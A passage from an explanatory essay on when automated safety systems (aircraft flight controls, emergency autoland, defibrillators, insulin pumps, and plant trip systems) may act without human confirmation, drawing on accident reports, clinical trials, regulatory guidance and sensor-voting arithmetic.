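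On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 apparently also cut the power after MCAS activated a second time. This stopped MCAS but did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Cutting the power also disabled their own electric control of the stabiliser. It appears from the data that the power was on again about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

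Had Boeing classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor. The assumption about pilots determined how much protection the hardware had to provide. The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and that none responded as assumed. It recommended changes to the certification process, which manufacturers were still using for other aircraft.

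Boeing's revised software uses both sensors. An FAA official told a congressional hearing that MCAS cannot operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that otherwise it can act only once until the problem is completely resolved (Air101, 2019). The readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees on the two accident flights, so this check would have prevented the activations. Like Auto GCAS, the new version does nothing when its sensor data is unreliable. A 2020 act of Congress also led the FAA to emphasise, in its 2024 guidance, that manufacturers should document how long pilots take to respond to failures.

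### Injuries before recovery on Qantas Flight 72

Comparing sensor readings doesn't always prevent an unwarranted action. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. They did so again less than three minutes later.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report traced both dives to one of the three units that supply the computers with air data. The unit was sending brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack data. Airbus had designed the computers to ignore a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as that time ran out, the computers accepted it. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not about to happen.

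The captain pulled back on his control stick at once. This seemed to have no effect at first, but the aircraft soon responded, having lost 650 feet in the first dive. He climbed back to 37,000 feet, fully recovering the lost altitude. But the dives had thrown people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling, injuring 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. This harm could not be undone, and it happened before the captain could prevent it.

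The Bureau knew of no similar dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in 28 million hours is within the FAA's limit for a hazardous failure, which covers serious injuries to a few people. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but it illustrates that an aircraft can meet the standard and still injure people through a false action.

### Emergency autoland

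Garmin, which makes cockpit equipment, designed its Emergency Autoland system on the assumption that the pilot would not respond. The system lands a small aircraft after the pilot has become incapacitated, and anyone on board can start it with a button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) explains that the system can also start automatically if the cabin loses pressure, if the aircraft has been flying unstably, or if the pilot has been inactive for some time.

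After an automatic start, the system waits two minutes before it takes control, so that the pilot can cancel. After someone presses the button, it waits no more than ten seconds. These veto windows suit this danger particularly well because a pilot who doesn't respond to two minutes of warnings in flight probably can't fly the aircraft. An unanswered security alert is weaker evidence of a problem, since the analyst may simply be asleep.

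Pilots can also cancel at any later time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the "AP" button on the autopilot's control panel. The ability to cancel can be dangerous, however, because a frightened passenger might disconnect the only thing flying the aircraft. For this reason, Garmin designed the touchscreen instructions to keep passengers' hands away from these controls, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service.

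The system handled its first real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks and the aircraft's emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically. The aircraft then selected an airport near Denver, flew there and landed safely. As of October 2026, this was still the only recorded real-world activation, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success is far too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

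The aircraft broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots were conscious. The operator said the pilots had chosen to leave the system on because the situation was complex, and that they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

Their decision undermined an assumption behind the system's certification. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that once an aircraft has lost its crew, a good outcome is quite unlikely. Even an imperfect landing system is much better than nothing in that case, so regulators accepted lower reliability than they require of the systems that land airliners in fog. The lower requirement also made the system affordable for small aircraft. But capable pilots can land by hand, so when they are on board the same failure rate may be too high. The flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by incapacitation, although a pilot in command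 may break any rule to the extent an emergency requires.

The automatic start also gives conscious pilots less control than they may need. On the King Air, the pilots could use only the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled the landing. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that the system doesn't account for other traffic or follow TCAS instructions, so another aircraft's TCAS may have to reverse its instruction. The system also won't abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway. A pilot who sees the obstruction can still take over, but only while the aircraft has enough height and speed to climb away. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating.

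## When may a medical device act without a clinician or patient?

An implanted defibrillator, like an emergency landing system, is meant for someone who may be unable to respond. Surgeons fit it in patients at risk of ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping. The patient collapses within seconds and usually dies within minutes without an electric shock. The device acts alone because the patient would be unconscious and a doctor would rarely arrive in time, so almost all the loss in the formula set out earlier occurs during the wait. A rule based on reversibility alone would make the device wait for confirmation, because a shock can't be undone.

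Doctors still choose how much evidence the device needs before it acts. For years they set it to respond almost immediately, but patients in a large trial did better when it waited.

### How long should a defibrillator wait?

The device measures the heart rate and responds when the rate stays above a threshold for a set time. It can first try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of weak, rapid pulses that may interrupt an abnormal rhythm, and give a shock if the pacing fails. But a fast rhythm isn't always dangerous. Ventricular tachycardia, which starts in the lower chambers, can turn into ventricular fibrillation but can also stop by itself. Atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms that start higher in the heart rarely need a shock. When the device treats one of these, it takes a false action, which cardiologists call inappropriate therapy.

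MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, tested whether waiting for more evidence would prevent these mistakes. Doctors randomly assigned 1,500 patients with no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to one of three defibrillator settings, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*.

| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
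|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200 to 249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The next table gives the share of patients in each group who had each outcome at least once.

| Outcome | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
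|---|---|---|---|
| Any false action | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| False pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| False shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Treatment of a real ventricular rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

A hazard ratio divides the rate of an event in one group by its rate in another. Compared with the conventional group, the hazard ratio for a first false action was 0.21 with the high-rate setting and 0.24 with the delayed one, so both settings cut the rate by more than three quarters. For death, the ratios were 0.45 (p = 0.01) and 0.56 (p = 0.06). The second p-value is slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

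The two settings prevented false actions in different ways. The high-rate setting never treats a rhythm below 200 beats per minute, so a false alarm in that range cannot trigger treatment. The delayed setting treats such rhythms, but only after a minute, by which time many have ended. The wait also gives the device time to check whether the rhythm comes from the lower chambers.

Both settings also more than halved the share of patients treated for real ventricular rhythms, yet patients fainted no more often. Many of those rhythms had apparently stopped without help. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes inappropriate treatment from unnecessary treatment, in which the device identifies the rhythm correctly but the patient would have recovered anyway. The paper cites an estimate that about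 35% of ventricular tachycardia episodes end by themselves. Even a detector with 100% precision could therefore act far too often, because precision measures whether the danger was real, not whether the patient needed treatment.

Other trials had similar results. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that less aggressive settings in the PREPARE study reduced the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%. In the ADVANCE III trial, waiting longer before treating reduced the rate of treatment by 37%. Neither trial found that patients were less safe.

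### Why did fewer patients die?

The number of patients who received a shock barely differed between the groups in MADIT-RIT, so fewer shocks can't easily explain the lower death rate. Most of the reduction in treatment was in pacing, which doctors had regarded as the gentle option. But Noordman and colleagues point out that pacing can turn a stable ventricular tachycardia into a faster one, or into fibrillation. Each burst lasts only seconds, but nobody can undo its effect if it goes wrong. If pacing explains the difference in deaths, the devices did serious damage by using a seemingly harmless treatment so freely.

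Shocks may also cause harm. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* lists weakened heart muscle, new abnormal rhythms and blood clots as possible effects. In an earlier trial, MADIT-II, patients who received false shocks had twice the risk of death, but this may be because they were sicker. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes a comparison where repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse prognosis, while shocks caused by a faulty lead (the wire to the heart) were not. If the electricity itself caused the harm, shocks from faulty leads should have had a similar effect.

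MADIT-RIT assigned patients to device settings at random, so differences in how sick the patients were are a less likely explanation for its result. But only about 34 patients died in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group, so chance could have exaggerated the difference. Death was also a secondary outcome, and the American College of Cardiology calls the findings hypothesis-generating. The trial gives strong evidence that waiting reduces false actions, but much weaker evidence about how many lives it saves.

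### Current settings and the mistakes nobody sees

The Heart Rhythm Society (2015) and its partner societies used this research to write a statement on how to program the devices. For patients who have never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm, they recommend that the device treat only rhythms at or above a threshold set between 185 and 200 beats per minute, and only after the fast rhythm has lasted at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats. The societies reaffirmed the statement in October 2020 and planned to reassess it by October 2025.

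Doctors still used similar settings in the study *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy*, published in September 2026. The devices recorded rhythms between 170 and 200 beats per minute without treating them. Above 200, they waited to treat until 30 of the last 40 beats had been that fast, which takes about nine seconds. They responded sooner above 250, because a heart beating that fast may pump too little blood to keep the patient conscious. The 60-second delay from MADIT-RIT has not become the norm, and Noordman and colleagues note that most treatments still come within ten seconds.

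Some doctors have set the threshold even higher. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. About 2% a year received a false treatment, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 220 is better than 200.

Waiting longer sometimes causes a missed detection. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges reports of patients who came to harm with the recommended settings, and it revises the settings for particular manufacturers' devices in response. It also warns against relying too much on such reports. Doctors record in detail when a device fails to treat a deadly rhythm, but a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never finds out.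 Anyone who tuned the device from incident reports alone would keep making it quicker to act. The update therefore gives more weight to randomised trials and large registries, which count both missed treatments and unnecessary shocks.

### Letting a conscious patient refuse the shock

Some patients need protection only for a while, for example after surgeons have removed an infected implant. They can wear a defibrillator vest, which sounds an alarm before it gives a shock and withholds the shock if the patient presses a response button. This veto window also works as a medical test. A patient in ventricular fibrillation can't press the button, so the lack of a response is good evidence that the shock is needed. ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, the manufacturer's guide for emergency crews, says that only the patient may press the buttons, because anyone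 else who pressed them would make an unconscious patient appear awake.

The length of the window depends on the heart rhythm. A competing vest, the ASSURE, gives its shock about 40 seconds after ventricular fibrillation begins but about 80 seconds after ventricular tachycardia begins, according to Innolitics' *ASSURE Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator (WCD) System*. Patients with tachycardia are more likely to be conscious and able to use the extra time.

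De Sensi and colleagues describe how patients used the buttons in WEARIT-II-EUROPE, a registry of 781 people. Ten patients received shocks for 13 dangerous episodes, and each episode ended after one shock. Another 22 patients withheld 47 shocks. In 23 of those cases the fast rhythm came from the upper chambers of the heart, so the patient prevented a mistaken shock. In the other 24 the vest correctly detected sustained ventricular tachycardia, but the patient was well enough to refuse the shock. A cardiologist reviewing only the heart tracing would probably have approved many of those 24 shocks, because the tracing doesn't show that the patient is still awake.

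A refusal shouldn't last forever, because the patient may get worse. *Clinical Update*, published by the manufacturer ZOLL, describes a conscious man with a heart rate of 204 who held off the shock for some time. He then fainted, and the vest delivered a shock that ended the abnormal rhythm. If the button had cancelled treatment for the rest of the episode, he might have died.

Patients can also prevent the vest from acting by taking it off. In VEST, a randomised trial, 48 of the 1,524 patients assigned to a vest died, and only 12 of them were wearing the vest when they died or when the event that led to their death occurred. Only nine patients received false shocks. Fighter pilots also lose the protection of ground avoidance when they switch it off.

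Noordman and colleagues propose giving people with implanted defibrillators a similar veto through a phone or smartwatch. The app would sound an alarm, and the implant would deliver a shock unless the patient pressed a button. After a refusal, the app would prompt the patient again every ten seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine, and every five minutes for the following hour. Above a certain heart rate, the implant would deliver the shock even if the patient kept refusing. The alarm would also give the patient time to climb down from a ladder or pull over before a shock.

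Nobody has tested the app. Noordman and colleagues list several drawbacks: the alarm could distract a driver, some patients might become anxious about withholding treatment, a bystander could press the button when the patient needed a shock, and criminals could hack the app. The wait would also have to be short for the fastest rhythms, and few people can get to a phone and make a sound medical decision within ten seconds.

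### Who presses the button on a public defibrillator?

The automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in stations and offices are for bystanders to use on someone who has collapsed. The bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the AED analyses the heart rhythm through them. If a shock is required, a semi-automatic AED prompts the bystander to press a button to deliver it, while a fully automatic one gives a warning and then delivers it. Both types determine automatically whether a shock is required, according to St John, the New Zealand ambulance service.

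A bystander who presses the button formally confirms the shock but usually can't judge whether the patient needs it, because most bystanders couldn't interpret a heart tracing. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) say that signs on AEDs should state that no training is needed. The bystander can check whether anyone is touching the patient, since the current could injure anyone who is.

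The rhythm analysis therefore has to be accurate by itself. The American Heart Association sets separate goals for different rhythms. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) compared these goals with the results of one AED model that the Paris Fire Brigade used on 285 patients.

| Rhythm | Correct advice | Goal | Result in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
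| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 94.9% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% (16 analyses) |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% | 99.7% |
| Other rhythms that a shock won't help | No shock | Over 95% | 99.3% |

The goals allow more missed detections than false alarms. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* explains that a wrong shock could stop a heart that was beating. The strictest goal is for the normal rhythm, where the patient has the most to lose. A missed detection also does harm, but the AED analyses the rhythm again, usually after two minutes, and may detect the problem then. One of the researchers works for the maker of the Paris model, and 16 analyses are too few to show that the model meets a 99% goal. Children are harder to assess. *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 analysis of AEDs used on children,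 found that the devices wrongly advised a shock for only three of 1,515 rhythms that didn't need one, but missed nine of the 85 that did.

These goals suit people who have already collapsed. Ventricular fibrillation is the first rhythm that rescuers observe in 23% to 67% of cardiac arrests, according to *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, so most of an AED's advice to shock is correct. If healthy people wore the same AED all day, it would give mostly false alarms because they rarely have this rhythm.

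Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 1,114 real uses of AEDs. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times, and 44 of these (4%) were wrong. Only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm, but a wrong shock can still cause harm. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator*, describe an AED that shocked a 47-year-old man after it mistook weak signals from the upper chambers of his heart for ventricular fibrillation. Its threshold for signal strength was lower than that of other models.

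People failed to deliver 59 of the 1,091 recommended shocks. In 33 cases the operator didn't give the shock, in 17 someone removed the AED, and in eight the operator pressed the "off" button. Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic AEDs could prevent most errors of use. Such AEDs might have delivered the 33 shocks that operators didn't give, but an AED can't shock a patient after someone has disconnected it.

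The main objection to fully automatic AEDs is that they might shock a rescuer or bystander. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, tested this with untrained people and a manikin, while an actor playing a bystander touched the manikin's arm. Both the rescuer and the bystander were clear of the manikin in 34% of shocks from the automatic AED and 18% from the semi-automatic one, which shocks only when the rescuer presses a button. The automatic AED gave more instructions, which may account for the difference. Requiring a button press didn't make people safer in this test, but with both designs at least one person was touching the manikin during most shocks.

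Automatic AEDs can also confuse people who expect a button. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) had 236 first-year medical students use either an automatic or a semi-automatic AED on a manikin. Without instruction, students took an average of 85 seconds to deliver a shock with the automatic type and 78 seconds with the semi-automatic. They cite an estimate that each minute of delay lowers survival by 10%, so a seven-second delay would lower it by about one percentage point. After a short lecture, everyone with a semi-automatic AED delivered the shock, but three students with an automatic one switched it off while looking for a shock button.

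### Pausing insulin and giving it

An insulin pump treats a danger that develops more slowly, so engineers had more freedom to choose what to automate first. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive. A pump supplies a small background flow and delivers larger doses, called boluses, to cover meals. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death.

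Nobody can remove insulin once it is under the skin, where it keeps working for several hours. Eating sugar compensates by raising blood sugar, but it leaves the insulin in place, and the patient must be awake to eat. By contrast, a pump can end a pause in delivery at any time. The undo window is hours long, after which a lack of insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

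Manufacturers accordingly automated pausing insulin before they automated delivering it. One early system stopped the insulin for up to two hours when a glucose sensor reading fell to a preset level, unless the patient restarted it. In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013), Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues tested it in a three-month trial of 247 patients prone to low blood sugar at night. Patients with automatic suspension had 31.8% fewer night-time episodes than those without it, and a combined measure of how low their blood sugar fell and for how long was 37.5% lower. Their long-term average blood sugar hardly changed, so the pauses did not undo the benefit of the insulin.

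Sherr and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of mistaken pauses by deliberately stopping insulin for two hours on nights when the patient's blood sugar was not low. Blood sugar was higher by morning, but the patients did not develop a dangerous build-up of acids. A mistaken two-hour pause was therefore tolerable, unlike a mistaken large dose.

Automatic dosing came later, in small steps. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system, which adjusted only the background flow of insulin. Tandem's Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised in 2019, can also give correction boluses when it predicts that blood sugar will exceed 180 mg/dL within half an hour. Because nobody can take back a dose once it is given, its action envelope limits each bolus to 60% of the calculated correction, no more than once an hour. If the calculated correction is two units, the patient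 gets 1.2, and the pump has an hour of new readings before it can give another. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, approved in the US in 2023, can give corrections as often as every five minutes, and subtracts insulin that is still working from earlier doses.

Both systems still need the user to announce meals and enter the carbohydrates. Sugar from a meal reaches the blood faster than insulin from under the skin can act, so a pump that waits for the sensor to show a rise responds too late. If it then gives a large dose to catch up, much of that insulin will still be working after the meal's sugar has gone. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, requires the user to enter only whether a meal is about the usual size, larger or smaller. The user no longer has to calculate a dose but still has to report the meal, because the sensor can't detect it in time.

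### Limits, fallback modes and taking over

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers insulin pumps and machines that adjust anaesthesia, oxygen or blood pressure drugs, all of which measure something in the patient's body and automatically change the treatment in response. The guidance makes recommendations, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. The underlying binding quality rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the FDA aligned them with the international standard ISO 13485. The agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar and asks manufacturers to check the new ones alongside the guidance.

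The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider limits on the highest and lowest amounts a device delivers, the total over time, and how quickly the amount can change. The total should include treatment that the body has not responded to yet. Otherwise, a pump could give dose after dose, each within the limit, because the first had not taken effect. Some limits are absolute. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

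A device also needs a fallback mode for when it detects a fault and stops controlling the treatment. Stopping the treatment itself is often unsafe. For example, a patient under anaesthesia could wake up during surgery. The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump can alert the staff and continue at a fixed rate set in advance. This may keep the patient safe for a while, but the pump can no longer check whether the rate is right, so a person has to take over.

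The fallback mode should not obstruct that person. Manufacturers should consider how long she will take to react, whether she can reach the controls, and what training she needs. They should also verify that users can do what the fallback requires. The device should tell her why it changed modes, how much drug it has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed, and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt her to enter any treatment she gave in the meantime. Otherwise it would count only its own doses toward the patient's total and could exceed the safe limit.

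A device that keeps a patient's vital signs normal can hide the fact that the patient is getting worse. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and a pump keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure. The pressure stays normal, so the monitor's alarm stays silent until the pump reaches its maximum dose. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would notice that she kept having to increase it. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display present and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and warn staff as it approaches its limits. Each increase may be small and easy to reverse, but staff need to see the trend while there is still time to find the bleeding.

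## When may a plant or power grid shut itself down?

Most industrial plants can protect people by shutting down, which a drug pump can rarely do for a patient. Engineers therefore let a plant shut itself down without confirmation, but require a person to decide whether to restart it. This works only if the plant is safe once stopped. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and power stations that disconnect to protect themselves can help cause a blackout.

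### A separate system for stopping the plant

Suppose a chemical reaction in a closed vessel gives off heat. The ordinary control system continually adjusts valves to keep the pressure steady. A fault in that system could drive the pressure up, so engineers add a separate safety instrumented system. Its sensors measure the pressure, and when the reading passes a fixed limit, its logic unit closes its own valves to cut off the feed. This shutdown, which engineers call a trip, happens without human confirmation.

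The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general. *Functional safety* (2016), better known as IEC 61511-1, adapts it to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining, and sets requirements for every stage from specifying the system to maintaining it. The pressure limit and the response to it form an action envelope.

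Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects something similar at nuclear sites. The 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* says that safety systems should avoid connections to systems outside the facility, and that people should be able to change their logic only through secured maintenance procedures. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version.

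The draft also asks for equipment that fails safely. On a process plant, this could be a valve that needs compressed air to stay open, with a spring that closes it if the air supply fails. The drawback is an occasional spurious trip, in which the protection system shuts down a healthy plant.

A plant can use its ordinary controls for small deviations and its safety system for larger ones. In ONR's example, a plant has a "High" alarm and a "High High" alarm. At "High", the plant is drifting from its preferred level but still operating normally, so an operator can correct it. At "High High", it has left the normal range and needs a prompt response, so the safety system acts automatically.

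### Why the plant doesn't restart itself

After a trip, the plant should stay in its safe state until an operator intervenes. The safety consultancy Kenexis discusses this principle in connection with IEC 61511. ONR's draft likewise says that safety actions and their alarms should not reset themselves, even if the original fault has gone.

Machinery has a similar rule. *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, PLCnext's documentation for an industrial controller, cites the section on manual reset in the standard ISO 13849-1. All safety functions must be working before anyone can reset the machine. The reset must be deliberate, and it only permits a restart, so someone must then give a separate start command.

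The earlier comparison of harms explains why a plant enters the safe state automatically but needs human confirmation to leave it. While the pressure is rising, most of the damage may occur before an operator answers. Once the plant has stopped, the danger usually stops growing, so the only loss from a delay is production. But a mistaken restart could cause the explosion that the trip prevented.

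The sensors are also less informative after a trip. Closing the feed valve lowers the pressure whether or not anyone has repaired the fault. A plant that restarted whenever the pressure looked normal could repeatedly return to danger, much as MCAS kept pushing down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX. A pressure sensor also can't detect a technician who has climbed into a stopped machine to clear a jam.

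A manual reset has its own risks. Kenexis describes an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and discusses cases where an automatic reset is safer. If the plant provides heat or cooling that people depend on, for example, a long wait for someone to reach a switch may do more harm than an automatic restart. An engineer should check that operators can reach the reset in the conditions likely to cause a trip.

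### How many sensors should agree?

A single faulty sensor could miss a real danger or shut down a healthy plant. Engineers can reduce these errors by installing several channels, each with its own sensor, and having them vote. Suppose the channels fail independently, and each has a 0.01 probability of missing a real danger and a 0.01 probability of tripping during a period without danger.

If either of two channels can trip the plant, which engineers call one-out-of-two voting, the system misses a danger only when both channels miss it:

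0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But a false trip in either channel shuts the plant down, and the probability of at least one is:

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

The second channel makes missed dangers 100 times rarer but roughly doubles the spurious trips. Requiring both channels to agree reverses these two figures. With three channels, engineers can require any two to agree. The system then makes an error only if two or three channels make the same one:

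3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This applies to both kinds of error, so two-out-of-three voting is about 33 times better than a single channel at avoiding each of them.

One-out-of-two voting still misses fewer dangers than two-out-of-three, so the choice depends on what each error costs. Ignoring the price of the third channel, one-out-of-two has the lower expected loss only if pL is more than 99 times (1 − p)F, where p is the probability of danger, L the loss from missing it and F the cost of a spurious trip. If one period in a thousand is dangerous, L must be more than about 99,000 times F. If a spurious trip costs $200,000, a missed danger would have to cost more than about $20 billion.

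### What the arithmetic leaves out

Channels are rarely independent. One technician may calibrate all three sensors wrongly, or the same design error may affect them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure. ONR warns in its draft that such failures limit the reliability of the whole system, however many channels the plant installs.

If a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects every channel at once, that cause has a probability of 0.001, and each channel's own errors have a probability of about 0.009.

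| Arrangement | Missed danger, independent | Spurious trip, independent | Missed danger, 10% shared | Spurious trip, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.0011 | 0.0189 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 0.0189 | 0.0011 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

Shared errors make one-out-of-two voting about eleven times as likely to miss a danger, and two-out-of-three voting about four times as likely. Adding more channels can't bring either probability of a miss below 0.001. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level. For a function the plant rarely needs, level 3 requires an average probability of failure between 0.0001 and 0.001, and level 2 between 0.001 and 0.01. The shared errors would move both voting arrangements from the level 3 range to the level 2 range.

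ONR's draft recommends diversity and segregation to reduce common-cause failure. A plant could measure both temperature and pressure, buy sensors from different makers, and run their cables along different routes, so that a single mistake or fire is less likely to disable everything.

Voting among sensors also does not make the other parts of the system more reliable. If three sensors vote but a single valve fails to close once in 100 attempts, the plant will fail to shut down in about 1.03% of dangerous situations, nearly always because of the valve.

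Maintenance changes the figures too. When a technician removes one of three voting channels, someone must decide how the remaining two will vote. If both must agree to trip the plant, the probability of missing a danger rises from 0.0003 to 0.0199. If either can trip it alone, spurious trips become more likely. Under ONR's draft, the operator of a nuclear site should justify in advance how many channels staff may take out of service and for how long.

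### When can a plant rely on its operators?

ONR's current guide for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), says that safety systems should start automatically for fast-acting faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. The design should not depend on any operator action for about the first 30 minutes. The guide notes that European nuclear regulators also use 30 minutes, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site as examples of minimum times.

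ONR chose the figure as a design rule because people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress and many alarms are sounding at once. It is not a measurement of how quickly operators respond, which would vary with the plant and the fault. Under the rule, designers must provide, for example, enough cooling water to last until the operators have had time to think.

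A plant that relies on its operators after that must still show that they would finish in time. The following invented case uses the steps in ONR's guide.

| Minutes after the fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The plant needs a safety system to operate |
| 5 | An alarm tells the operators |
| 25 | The operators have probably diagnosed the fault and planned a response |
| 35 | Earliest time at which the safety analysis may assume they begin to act |
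| 45 | They finish the action |
| 60 | Last moment at which the safety system can start and still prevent harm |

The plan leaves a margin of 15 minutes. If the safety system had to start by minute 40, the plan would fail, even though the operators would probably have finished by minute 35. The designer would then have to make the response automatic or give strong reasons for an exception.

ONR's guide counts the 30 minutes from the alarm, while the European regulators count from the event that caused the fault. ONR's new draft also counts from the fault, so in this example the operators' action could begin at minute 30.

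For work outside the control room, ONR expects the analysis to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis and then add time for communication, travel and the task. An hour may not be enough if the route is long or the fault has filled a corridor with steam.

ONR accepts shorter times for some simple tasks. A crane driver who is already controlling a load can respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the signal is clear and the right action is always to stop. A security analyst who receives an ambiguous alert while working on something else is in nearly the opposite position. ONR's conditions for shortening the time can be applied to security, although the nuclear figure itself can't simply be transferred. The conditions are an unmistakable signal, a simple action, no competing demands, everything the person needs within reach, and clear feedback that the action worked.

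Under the 30-minute rule, operators may still act earlier, either to start a safety system before it starts itself or to step in if it fails. But they should not be able to stop a safety system that is responding correctly to a continuing danger. An F-16 pilot, by contrast, can cancel the plane's automatic ground avoidance at any time. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut the flow, and about half the core melted.

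ONR's rule covers accidents that the plant was designed to withstand. For more severe accidents, analysts use their best estimate of how long people would take to act. But ONR tells inspectors to treat claims of quick action with considerable caution, because operators have practised responding to such accidents only in exercises and limited simulations.

### When the stopped plant is still dangerous

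Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat as radioactive material decays. Immediately after shutdown, this heat is roughly 6% to 7% of the reactor's full thermal power. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat in operation would still produce about 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling stopped.

In 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically after an earthquake. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup power equipment, cooling failed, and all three cores melted. The automatic shutdown had worked, but reaching a safe state also required continued cooling.

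ONR's draft therefore refers to a "stable, safe state". ONR expects electricity, water, compressed air and other essential services to last long enough to bring the plant to that state and keep it there. The designer must also analyse what would happen if both the normal and backup supplies failed.

Restarting can be dangerous even when the shutdown was safe. During a restart, temperatures and flows change quickly, and operators perform tasks they rarely practise. In 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

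Engineers should include the risk that a restart causes a serious accident in F, the loss from a spurious trip. If each restart had a one in 10,000 chance of causing such an accident, ten spurious trips a year would raise the yearly chance of one by about one in 1,000.

### The Iberian blackout

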